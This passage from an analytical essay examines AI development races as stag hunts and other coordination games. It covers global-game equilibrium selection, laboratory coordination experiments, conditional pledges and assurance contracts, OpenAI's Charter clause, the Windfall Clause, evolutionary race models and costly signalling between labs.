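The proof comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993). In a global game, chance picks the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error. The paper shows that in games with two players and two choices, as the errors shrink towards zero, players who rule out bad strategies step by step must end up with the risk-dominant choice.

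In Grace's race, for example, with her other numbers fixed, building is better whatever the rival does if the risk of catastrophe is below 45%, and passing is better whatever the rival does if it is above 90%. Suppose each lab makes a private estimate of the risk that could be off by a percentage point or two. A lab that estimates 46% would pass only if it were 96% sure its rival would too. It can't be that sure, because the rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower than its own as higher, and may well be below 45%, so the lab builds.

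A lab with an estimate of 47% can infer that a rival at 46% would build, so it builds too, and the argument repeats at 48%, 49% and so on. The argument stops at 60%, where the trust threshold has fallen to one half and passing becomes risk-dominant. A lab at 60% has even odds that its rival will pass, which is enough to meet the threshold. A matching argument works down from 90%, so labs pass if their estimates are above 60%.

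At Grace's figure of 50%, then, two labs could judge the danger almost perfectly and prefer a joint pause, yet both still build. More accurate private estimates wouldn't prevent this, but a public estimate might if both labs accepted it and each knew that the other had. Neither would then need to wonder whether its rival had privately reached a lower one.

Cooperation is harder in larger groups. In van Damme and Carlsson's version for many hunters, a hare is worth some fraction of a share in the deer, and that fraction is also the trust threshold. Five hunters go after the deer only if the fraction is below one fifth when the hunt needs everybody, or below two fifths when it can succeed with one hunter missing. None of the lab thresholds in the first table would be low enough for five players in either case.

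The result depends on what the players are unsure about. It holds when they are all estimating the same thing, such as the number of hares in the forest. When each hunter has his own chance of meeting a hare, as in the party of five, cooperation can survive. Van Damme and Carlsson thought the right model depended on the case. Labs probably face both kinds of doubt, since they are all estimating a common danger but each may also be tempted by private circumstances, such as a funding crisis that the others don't know about.

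People may not follow such long chains of reasoning. Van Damme and Carlsson conceded that their proof requires much more rationality than Rousseau credited to his hunters. *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's (2006) survey of coordination experiments, describes one by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio that resembles a global game. Members of fixed groups of eight played 75 stag hunts in pairs, and the value of the safe choice changed at random from round to round. When the safe choice was worth more than half the best payoff, and was therefore risk-dominant, players still made the cooperative choice 65% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90% in the last ten.

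### Coordination in the laboratory

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) provides the best-known evidence of coordination failure. In its minimum-effort game, each player picks an effort level from 1 to 7, and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest level anyone picks. If all choose 7, each gets 1.30. If all choose 1, each gets 0.70. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 gets only 0.10. Any level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and all players do best when everyone chooses 7.

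Groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds and learned only their payoffs after each. Devetag and Ortmann report that effort choices soon fell to the lowest level. In some sessions, the experimenters then removed the penalty for choosing more effort than the minimum. Players quickly moved to the best equilibrium but fell back to the worst once the penalty returned. Pairs who stayed together for the whole game reached the best outcome, but people who met a new partner each time did not.

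The payoffs help explain the difference. Raising effort by one level costs 0.10 and brings in 0.20 if it also raises the minimum, so it is worthwhile if the chance that everyone else will go at least as high is above one half. That means being 50% sure of the other person in a pair, but about 95% sure of each of the other 15 people in a group of 16, if they choose independently. Each of five labs needs about the same confidence in each of the others when the threshold is 80%. Later experiments reviewed by Devetag and Ortmann found the same collapse in groups as small as six, which is closer to the number of leading labs.

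The comparison with firms is limited because the players could not talk and saw the group's result without learning who was responsible for it. Labs know one another and interact for years, so they are more like the fixed pairs than the large groups. Devetag and Ortmann concluded from the later studies that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in experiments and outside them. They list many changes that help players coordinate, including a higher reward for the best outcome and more rounds to experiment in. In one experiment, a small group that had learned to cooperate kept doing so as it grew, if it grew slowly and newcomers knew its history. This somewhat supports starting with two or three labs and adding others later.

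Talking beforehand is among the most effective of these changes. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues used a stag hunt in which two cooperators get 1,000 each, a lone cooperator gets nothing, and the safe choice always pays 800. The trust threshold is 80%, the same as in Grace's race. Without communication, pairs often failed to cooperate. Letting one player announce an intention helped, but many pairs still failed. When both players could announce their intentions, pairs always reached the better equilibrium. Devetag and Ortmann also report that free, nonbinding statements of intended effort were enough to bring groups quickly to the best outcome in the minimum-effort game.

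This is encouraging for labs, but Cooper and colleagues' players had no motive to mislead. A player who meant to take the 800 would get it whatever the partner did. A lab that meant to race would gain from persuading its rival to hold back, so its promises are harder to believe. According to Devetag and Ortmann, two later experiments found evidence that talk helps less when the payoffs give speakers such a motive. In every experiment of this kind, the experimenters also chose the payoffs and showed them to everybody, so the players knew they were in a stag hunt, whereas labs would first have to convince one another of that.

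### People and language models in an AI race

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han has a story closer to AI development, but its game is not a plain stag hunt, because in any single round a player earned more by developing unsafely, whatever the opponent did. Unsafe development earned 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or half of it in a tie. The winner's risk of losing everything was proportional to the share of rounds they had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

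In this game, a player is tempted to make an unsafe move even when certain that the other will always be safe. If both players are safe throughout a nine-round race, each gets 59. If the other player is always safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize. Even with the maximum risk set at 90%, that move carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, and the expected payoff is about 99. The main deterrent is that the opponent may respond with unsafe moves too.

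Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and copying the opponent's last move after either a safe or an unsafe start. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, every equilibrium among these strategies leads to constant unsafe play. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy. Players never had to choose between a good and a bad equilibrium at the same risk level, as they would in a stag hunt. The game would become a stag hunt if players had to commit in advance to being always safe or always unsafe. Over nine rounds, the trust threshold would then be about 68% at a maximum risk of 60% and about 3% at 90%.

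People's choices varied much less with the risk than these calculations do. Only the 10% condition, which the experimenters added later, differed significantly from the other two. The appetite for risk that players reported in an earlier task did not predict how safely they played.

The experiment is better evidence of how people react to a rival's risky moves than of how much assurance a lab would need. Players saw each other's previous move, accumulated risk and progress after every round, whereas labs see little of one another's safety work. An accident in the experiment hurt only the player who caused it, but the lab races that are stag hunts depend on a shared catastrophe, in which a careful lab suffers from a rival's carelessness. The participants were also individuals recruited online, not boards answering to investors.

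*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compares seven language models with 340 people from the earlier experiment over the first five rounds of the same game. Each model played against copies of itself. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close at 54%. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and Claude Opus 5 33%. Three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%.

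Players with similar averages could play very differently. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, people used all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. The opponent's previous move strongly affected people's choices but hardly predicted GPT-5-nano's. Assurance could have little effect on such a player, since its behaviour barely depends on what the other player does.

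Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano made them 83% to 87% of the time. These figures don't test the calculation for several labs, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game, either. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model that was not one of the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Changing the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking also raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Results this sensitive to one sentence in the instructions are poor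 evidence of how firms with their own owners, staff and finances would behave.

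## Conditional and reciprocal pledges

In a stag hunt, a lab needs confidence in its rivals because it has to act before it knows what they will do. With a conditional pledge, a lab can promise to be careful only once its rival has made the same promise. This removes the risk of being the only careful lab, which is what made it hesitate, though each lab still has to trust the other to keep its promise.

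### How matching changes the game

Take the running example, with its payoffs of 10, 1, 8 and 5, and give each lab a third option, a pledge to be careful if the other lab is careful or makes the same pledge. These are the payoffs to the lab choosing the row:

| | Rival is careful regardless | Rival makes the pledge | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be careful regardless | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Make the pledge | 10 | 10 | 5 |
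| Cut corners | 8 | 5 | 5 |

In every column, the pledge does at least as well as the alternatives. If the rival cuts corners, the pledge never takes effect and the lab gets a payoff of 5. A lab can therefore make this pledge with no confidence in its rival, whereas it had to be two-thirds sure that the rival would be careful before it would be careful unconditionally.

The pledge helps in a prisoner's dilemma too. If a careless lab with a careful rival got 12 instead of 8, two labs that pledged would still get 10 each, and neither would gain by withdrawing its pledge. But unlike in the stag hunt, each would gain 2 by secretly breaking its pledge, so someone would have to enforce the pledges.

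All this assumes that labs keep a pledge once it is matched. If they can break it, signing only returns them to the original stag hunt, with its threshold of two thirds. A lab that intends to race also has a motive to sign, because it gets 8 if its rival is careful and only 5 if its rival is careless. A fine for breaking the pledge lowers the threshold, as any penalty for carelessness does, and if the fine is above 3, no lab gains by signing with the intention of cheating.

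A right to withdraw helps even without a fine. Suppose the honest lab discovers a breach a quarter of the way through the agreement and immediately stops being careful. It gets 4 instead of 1, the cheat gets 5.75 instead of 8, and the threshold drops to 19%. If the breach stays hidden until the end, the right to withdraw makes no difference.

### Assurance contracts

With more than two labs, the pledge naturally takes the form of an assurance contract, which binds its signatories only once enough others have signed. Crowdfunding sites work this way when they collect supporters' money only if the total reaches a target. In the earlier example of five labs, each lab had to be about 95% sure that each rival would hold back before it would do so itself. If a contract took effect only when all five had signed, a lab could sign first without that confidence.

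Unanimity, however, gives every lab a veto. A lower quorum, such as four of the five, removes the veto but exposes the four to whatever the fifth does. It may also tempt each lab to be the one that stays out. "Everyone" is also hard to define because new labs enter the industry. A contract among all the leading labs of 2020 would have left out Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

An assurance contract also leaves one bad equilibrium, in which neither lab signs. A lab that expects its rival to refuse gets 5 whether or not it signs, so it may not bother. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor promises to pay signers a bonus if too few people sign. With a bonus of 0.5, a lab whose rival refuses gets 5.5 by signing and 5 by refusing. If the rival signs, the lab gets 10 by signing and 5 by refusing. Signing is now better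 whatever the rival does, so both labs sign and the sponsor pays nothing.

The sponsor risks misjudging the labs. If one of five would rather race than join any pause, the sponsor owes the other four a bonus. A lab that knows this can sign just to collect the money, so signatures on a failed contract would be poor evidence of which labs wanted to cooperate.

Both kinds of contract need a countable act. Not starting a training run above a stated amount of computing might qualify, but "taking safety seriously" would not. They also need a deadline, because otherwise each lab can wait to see who else signs, and in Tabarrok's version nobody would know when the bonus fell due. Finally, they need somebody to hold the signatures, declare whether the quorum has been reached and act against a signatory that cheats. Enforcement is easy in crowdfunding because the site takes the money and the supporter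 can't take it back. A lab can't hand over a year of restraint in advance, though it could deposit money that it would lose by cheating. The deposit would have to be large relative to the gain from winning.

Labs can't easily supply all this themselves, and a joint promise to slow down may also run into competition law. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole field, because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement doesn't commit the employees or their employers to anything.

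### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The best-known conditional pledge by an AI lab is in OpenAI's Charter, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) says was first published in April 2018. The pledge responds to a concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

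Most of that trigger is a matter of judgement. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves room to argue about "most" and "highly". The odds are a forecast, so OpenAI could put a rival's chance at 45% while the rival put it at 60%. The Charter gives no test for good values or concern with safety. It also doesn't cover what happens if several labs, including OpenAI, all have better-than-even odds.

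The Charter also doesn't name a judge, which leaves the decision to OpenAI. OpenAI would have a strong incentive to find a rival too far from success or not careful enough, because accepting one would mean giving up the biggest prize in its industry. If each lab thinks its own system is safer than anyone else's, like Grace's sprinter on thin ice who trusts himself more than Bob, no rival would ever qualify. A rival can't invoke the clause either, because the Charter provides no way to apply, appeal or complain. Talks over terms would start only when a lab was close to winning, when OpenAI would have the most to give up and the least time to reach an agreement.

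The promise would still be worth something to a leading rival that believed it, because a leader with nobody close behind has room to take more precautions. In the Armstrong model with full information and an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.5 ahead of the next team would raise its safety level from 0.1 to 0.5 if OpenAI dropped out. However, the rival doesn't have to promise to take those precautions. It might even hurry to qualify for OpenAI's help sooner, and that help could speed it up further.

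OpenAI's pledge to stand aside for a rival close to AGI is conditional but not reciprocal. A rival's success triggers it, whereas in a stag hunt the trigger would be the rival's own promise. OpenAI therefore has no assurance that anyone will stand aside for it when it leads. In a reciprocal version, two labs would agree, before either knew who would lead, that the one behind would help the one ahead. Each would give up a chance of winning in return for a safer position if it led. The pledge also leaves out the most dangerous case, a careless rival close to AGI, because OpenAI promised to yield only to a project it approved of.

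The clause was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but the company seems to have stopped relying on it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five principles for OpenAI and includes no promise to step aside. Altman expected periods in which the company would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026), a Euronews report, said that the company would no longer step aside. That is an inference from the omission, since Altman neither mentioned the Charter nor withdrew anything in it. But he promised to explain when and why OpenAI's operating principles change, and he did not explain this change. By June, OpenAI (2026) was describing the five new principles as the guide to its work.

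Another commitment that depended on AGI lapsed in the same week. Under OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, the arrival of AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Unlike the Charter clause, this condition had a named counterparty with money at stake. Willison noted on 27 April, the day after Altman's post, that the condition appeared to be gone.

The main legal dispute over OpenAI's promises concerned its corporate restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that the company should be held to its articles of incorporation, and quoted its president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the goal "isn't to be the ones to build it". The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring but obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding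 on safety and security. Under the Charter, the mission is fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps somebody else build safe AGI. A director could therefore cite this duty as a reason to stand aside for a rival, but the duty doesn't require OpenAI to do so.

In more recent commitments, a lab takes a less demanding step alone and leaves the more demanding ones until others join. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) unilaterally committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and called on governments to make other companies do the same. He left limits on the rate of progress to a second step, which needs coordination across the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added further voluntary steps and outlined legislation that would include speed limits. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed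 a starting point for shared safety standards. A law or common standard would make every lab's restraint depend on the same rule, so no lab would have to judge whether a rival deserved its help.

### A pledge that shrinks the prize

The Windfall Clause has a more measurable trigger. A firm that adopts it promises to give away part of any enormous profits it makes from AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, originally for the sake of fairness. Firms might agree to it early because such profits seem remote, so the promise costs little in expected revenue.

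Bova and colleagues give a formula for how far the clause reduces enmity in the Armstrong model. Let *f* be the share of the prize that the winner must give away. Let *h* be how bad the firms consider a donation, from 0 if it is as good as winning to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause makes the firms behave as if their enmity were

*e*′ = *e*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *fh*).

If firms pledge everything, *f* is 1 and enmity falls to zero. No firm then has a reason to cut safety, and each expects a payoff of 1 − *h* whoever wins. A firm gains by signing if this is more than its expected payoff without the clause. The table assumes that every firm knows all the firms' capabilities once the race begins and that *μ* is 2. The last column gives the highest *h* at which firms would still pledge everything.

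| Race | Risk of disaster without the clause | A firm's expected payoff without it | Highest acceptable *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, *e* = 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Two firms, *e* = 1 | 42% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Five firms, *e* = 0.5 | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Five firms, *e* = 1 | 67% | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. In the third row, they would accept even causes they like less than letting a rival keep the profits, because a disaster would be worse than either. Bova and colleagues warn against deliberately making a race more dangerous to encourage firms to sign, since the negotiations might fail and the added danger would remain.

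The model depends heavily on *h*. A firm that cared only about its own profits would see no difference between giving the prize away and losing it in a disaster, so its *h* would be 1. The formula then leaves enmity unchanged, and the firm has given up money without any benefit. Who chooses the causes also matters, because rivals might value the donations less if the winner alone chose.

A leading firm might also wait to sign until it knows it is ahead. Suppose its lead is half the enmity, so that without a clause it would choose a safety level of 0.5 and expect a payoff of 0.5. If *h* is 0.2, promising 56% of the prize is enough for the firm to choose total safety, and its expected payoff rises to 0.89. The firm gains because the promise gives its pursuer less reason to chase it.

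Bova and colleagues go too far when they conclude from results like this that firms which signed early would not want to leave once they learned their positions. By their own condition for when the clause benefits a firm, a leader sometimes would. With *h* at 0.2, a leader that had pledged everything would expect a payoff of 0.8, but it would expect more without the clause whenever its safety level was above 0.8 anyway. The leader is that far ahead 64% of the time in the race with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, but only 8% of the time with five firms and an enmity of 1. The clause is therefore most stable in the fiercest races, while in a milder one the eventual winner would often want to leave.

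Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract to get around the problem of who signs first, but a court or some other body would still have to collect any money owed. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that a firm rich and powerful enough to owe the money might be able to obstruct the proceedings.

### What happens when developers copy success

Developers in the models so far calculate their best choice. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts assumed instead that developers copy whoever does well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a population of 100 virtual developers who race in pairs. Each round, a developer either pays 1 to develop safely and moves one step, or develops unsafely at no cost and moves 1.5 steps. The pair share a market worth 4 a round in proportion to their speeds, and whoever first completes 100 steps wins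 10,000. An unsafe winner may lose everything in a disaster. After racing, developers tend to adopt the strategies of more successful ones, and occasionally one tries a strategy at random.

The next table gives the average payoff per round to a developer who is always safe or always unsafe, at four levels of risk. Two safe developers each receive 51, and a developer who is safe when the other is not receives 0.6.

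| Risk of disaster if always unsafe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 122 | 62 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 61 | 31 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 46 | 23 | Stag hunt, threshold 81% |
| 90% | 15 | 8 | Stag hunt, threshold 17% |

Han and colleagues divide the range of risks into three zones. Below a risk of about 33%, unsafe development spreads and leaves everyone better off. Above about 78%, safe development spreads. They call the range in between the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off developing safely but unsafe development spreads anyway.

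The dilemma zone contains two games. Up to a risk of about 67% it is a prisoner's dilemma, and from there to 78% it is a stag hunt in which unsafe development is risk-dominant. When developers copy successful strategies, the population moves to the risk-dominant choice, just as Skyrms's hunters ended up hunting hares. Assurance could therefore keep developers choosing safe development only in the upper part of the zone, where the game is a stag hunt.

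The claim that unsafe development is best for everyone at low risk depends on Han and colleagues' choice to average payoffs over the rounds played. Two unsafe developers reach the prize in two thirds of the time, so it counts for 50% more. Averaging makes sense if winners immediately start another race. If the prize comes only once, two unsafe developers share the same 10,000 as two safe ones and also risk losing it, so joint safety is better at any risk above about 1%. Regulators worried about a single, irreversible transition to advanced AI should therefore be wary of warnings about stifling innovation that are based on this model.

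Han and colleagues also tested a reciprocal strategy, in which a conditional developer is safe in the first round and then copies the other developer's last move. This is "I will if you will" without a contract, and it usually works well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the race model, it makes no difference when the race is short and the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way. An unsafe opponent gains a half-step lead in the first round, and the conditional developer then matches its speed but never catches up, so it loses the whole prize. In long races, where the earnings in each round matter more than the final prize, conditional and safe developers take over the population. When the risk is low, they can be too cautious, in which case Han and colleagues recommend encouraging more risk.

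In a short race, adding teams enlarges the dilemma zone until the zone in which safety spreads on its own disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include a team that cuts corners and wins.

### Sanctions, rewards and voluntary commitments

Copying a rival's last move comes too late in a short race, so *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives safe developers ways to change a rival's speed. A developer can punish unsafe conduct, for instance by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, though this somewhat slows its own progress. It can also reward safe conduct by sharing knowledge or staff.

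Punishment reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone even when it is inefficient. If it slows both sides equally and is severe enough to halt them, safety becomes risk-dominant throughout the zone. But punishment that greatly slows its target and barely slows the punisher also suppresses unsafe development at low risks, where such development is beneficial in the model. Rewards avoid that problem but help only if the receiver gains more speed than the giver loses. A reward that adds 1 to the receiver's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's lowers the risk at which safety becomes risk-dominant from 78% to 67%. Few developers who give rewards persist, because they lose out to safe developers who only receive them, but they help safe development spread while they last.

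The closest of these models to an assurance contract comes from Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Before racing, each of two developers can offer to commit to safety in every round, and the commitment stands only if both agree. A developer that signs and then cuts corners faces a penalty, either from its partner or from an outside institution. One that refuses to sign can develop unsafely without penalty. The population can include developers who:

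- sign and stay safe, but leave punishment to others;
- sign, stay safe and punish a partner who cheats;
- sign and cheat;
- refuse to sign, but stay safe anyway;
- refuse to sign and develop unsafely.

Those who sign in good faith develop unsafely when they find no partner, so their safety is truly conditional.

Han and colleagues found that this arrangement produced more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone, without discouraging risk-taking where the danger was low. It also led to the better outcome for the population in every kind of short race they studied. The payoffs above may explain why. At a risk of 60%, two developers who keep a commitment get 51 each instead of 31. A developer that broke the commitment would get 61, so the penalty has to exceed 10. At a risk of 70%, it would get only 46, less than it would get by keeping the commitment, so the penalty mainly guards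 against a partner's mistakes or mistrust.

An outside institution has a clear advantage over a partner, which has to slow itself down to punish. In one of their cases, punishing takes 1 from the cheat's speed and 0.3 from the punisher's. The cheat drops to 0.5 steps a round and the punisher to 0.7, so the honest developer can catch up and win. In another, punishing takes 1 from each side's speed. The honest developer then stops, while the cheat continues at 0.5 steps a round and wins. Partners also have a reason to leave the punishing to others, as the first group on the list does.

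The case for voluntary commitments is weaker for AI labs than for these virtual developers. In the simulation, as in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, developers see each other's last move, and a disaster ruins only the developer who took the risk. If a catastrophe would hit everyone, a lab that honestly refuses to sign is as dangerous to the signatories as one that signs and cheats, and letting it go unpunished is much harder to defend. The simulation also has a hundred developers that race repeatedly and imitate each other, so its results may be a poor guide to the four or five leading labs, which expect to run the decisive race once.

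### The proposals side by side

The table compares the main pledges and reciprocal arrangements proposed before 2023. OpenAI's clause is the only one that a leading lab wrote for itself, and its last two columns are empty.

| Proposal | Who promises | Trigger | Reciprocal? | Verification | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle on race avoidance (2017) | Teams developing AI | None, since it always applies | No | None | None |
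| Charter clause of OpenAI (2018) | OpenAI | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first | No | None | None |
| Taking turns to open up, from Askell and colleagues (2019) | AI companies | The other company's last step | Yes, in small steps | Each company sees what the other opens | The other company stops opening up |
| Peer punishment, from Han and colleagues (2020) | Safe developers | A rival's unsafe move | No | Assumed, after each round | Slower progress for the offender and the punisher |
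| Windfall Clause, as Bova and colleagues model it (2021) | Every competitor | Extremely large profits, once all have signed | Yes | Company accounts | Legal action, if the winner can't obstruct it |
| Safety commitment, from Han and colleagues (2021) | Pairs of developers | The other developer also commits | Yes | Assumed, after each round | Slower progress, at the hands of the partner or an institution |

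## Signals and verification

Under most of the pledges proposed before 2023, nobody was responsible for checking that a lab kept its word. A rival would have had to judge a pledge by its wording, what the lab gave up to make it, or what the lab let outsiders inspect.

### When a promise carries no information

Cheap talk is communication that doesn't affect the payoffs and binds nobody. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that in some stag hunts it conveys no information. In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 8 and a lone cooperator gets nothing, so the trust threshold is seven eighths. Even a player who intends to defect wants the other to cooperate, because a defector then gets 8 instead of 7. Players will therefore promise to cooperate whatever they intend to do, so the listener learns nothing from the promise.

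The argument works only if T is higher than P, as it is in the running example of two labs and in Grace's race. It doesn't apply to Skyrms's hare hunters, who get the same payoff whatever the others do and so have no reason to lure anyone into hunting deer.

The economist Joseph Farrell proposed a less demanding test than Aumann's, and *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) contrasts the two. Farrell thought a listener should believe a statement of intent if it is "self-committing", meaning that a speaker who expects to be believed would want to carry it out. A promise to cooperate in a stag hunt passes, since a speaker who is believed gets 9 by cooperating and 8 by defecting. Aumann also required the statement to be "self-signaling", meaning that the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true, and the promise fails that test. If a lab would rather beat a careful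 rival than be careful alongside it, its promise to be careful fails Farrell's test too.

Experiments partly support each side. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that agreements were fragile when players had a strict preference about what the other player did, as Aumann had argued. Charness (1998) let one player send a message before a game of Aumann's kind. When the sender chose the message before the action, players cooperated 94% of the time after a message promising cooperation, compared with 35% when nobody could send messages. When the sender had already chosen an action, the message made no significant difference.

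It also matters whether a lab speaks before or after it decides. Rivals have more reason to discount what a lab says about being careful if it already has a training run under way, because it is like the sender who has already decided. A lab that announces a plan for next year is more like the sender who has yet to decide.

### What a signal has to cost

A costly signal is an act that burdens a trustworthy party less than an untrustworthy one. An act that burdens and benefits both equally is no evidence of intent. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

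How much more an untrustworthy lab must stand to lose from the act than a trustworthy one depends on how much trust there is already. Suppose a lab must be two-thirds sure that its rival is trustworthy before it will cooperate, and that a trustworthy rival would always send a certain signal. If the lab starts out 60% sure, receiving the signal is enough as long as an untrustworthy rival would send it less than three quarters of the time. If the lab starts at 20%, an untrustworthy rival would have to send it less than one time in eight.

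Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a numerical version of Kydd's model. A trustworthy player gets 2 from joint cooperation and 1 from defecting alone, and an untrustworthy player gets the reverse. Either kind gets 0 if both defect and −1 for cooperating alone. The players play two rounds, and first-round payoffs are *α* times second-round payoffs. An untrustworthy player might cooperate in the first round to exploit its partner in the second.

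Let *t* be the probability, below one half, that each player assigns to the other being trustworthy. With these payoffs, bluffing isn't worthwhile if *α* is at least 2*t*, and a trustworthy player will risk cooperating first if *α* is at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). So the first round has to be worth between 40% and 67% of the second when trust is 20%, and between 20% and 25% when trust is 10%. If the stakes are smaller, an untrustworthy player would cooperate too, so cooperation proves nothing. The joint training schemes that GoodAI's workshop suggested had this problem. Larger stakes make cooperating first too dangerous for a trustworthy player. Kydd concluded that a suitable range always exists, however little the players trust each other.

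That conclusion depends on how much an untrustworthy lab can gain by cooperating at first and defecting later. Suppose that, in the running example with payoffs of 10, 1, 8 and 5, an untrustworthy lab gets 12 instead of 8 for being careless while the other is careful. A first round can then fully separate trustworthy labs from untrustworthy ones only if each lab gives the other at least a 25% chance of being trustworthy. Below that, any test demanding enough to expose an untrustworthy lab is too risky for a trustworthy one to take.

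In a laboratory test of Kydd's reassurance model, Yoder and Haynes found that trustworthy players recognised each other best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd expected. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two further difficulties in the case of a United States that might gain a decisive advantage from AI. First, how a state behaves while others can still resist it is poor evidence of how it will behave once they can't, and a penalty that seems large today may seem trivial compared with what the state could gain then. Second, its leaders or their aims may change. Both problems also apply to labs. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a suitable rival, but in 2026 its chief executive left that promise out of the company's principles.

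Signals differ in when the sender pays. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner distinguished four kinds in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University:

- **Tying hands:** the sender makes a public commitment and pays if it breaks it.
- **Sunk costs:** the sender pays at the start, for example by building a testing facility.
- **Instalment costs:** the sender keeps paying, for example by submitting to continuing checks.
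- **Reducible costs:** the sender pays at the start but can earn the money back, for example through research that makes its models easier to understand.

Patell and Guest doubt that a public commitment would bind a state on the verge of dominance. States punish broken promises in their later dealings, and a dominant state would have less to fear from such punishment. A lab that expected a permanent lead might care just as little about its reputation.

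### Acts of restraint before 2023

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, was the best-known act of restraint by a lab in this period. In February 2019 the company announced the model but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released bigger versions in May and August and the largest in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the nine months gave OpenAI time to study the risks of each version before releasing the next, and gave others time to adapt.

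OpenAI's staged release was weak evidence that it would slow down in a race. Delaying the largest version took staff time and drew some criticism from other researchers, but OpenAI lost no sales, since it was not yet selling access to its models, and it could keep training larger ones. A lab that wanted to keep a capability from its competitors would also have withheld the model. Outsiders could verify that the largest version wasn't public, but they couldn't see what OpenAI was building in the meantime.

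Other developers did respond. In an August 2019 update, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size version. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, adopted a similar staged approach, as did researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. AI21 Labs released only a version of its model that was about as large as the models already public. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

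This looks like reciprocity, though some of these developers may simply have shared OpenAI's worries about misuse. It was also incomplete, since students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that they could. Caution spread about publishing models but not about training them. Nvidia trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, when OpenAI's largest had 1.5 billion.

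OpenAI concluded that coordination is "difficult, but possible". Before the announcement, it didn't know how soon other labs would publish something similar. Afterwards, it mostly couldn't find out how far the replications had got, because researchers usually keep results private until they publish. It wasn't clear whom to approach at another organisation, or how to discuss unreleased work. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that labs build channels for such conversations.

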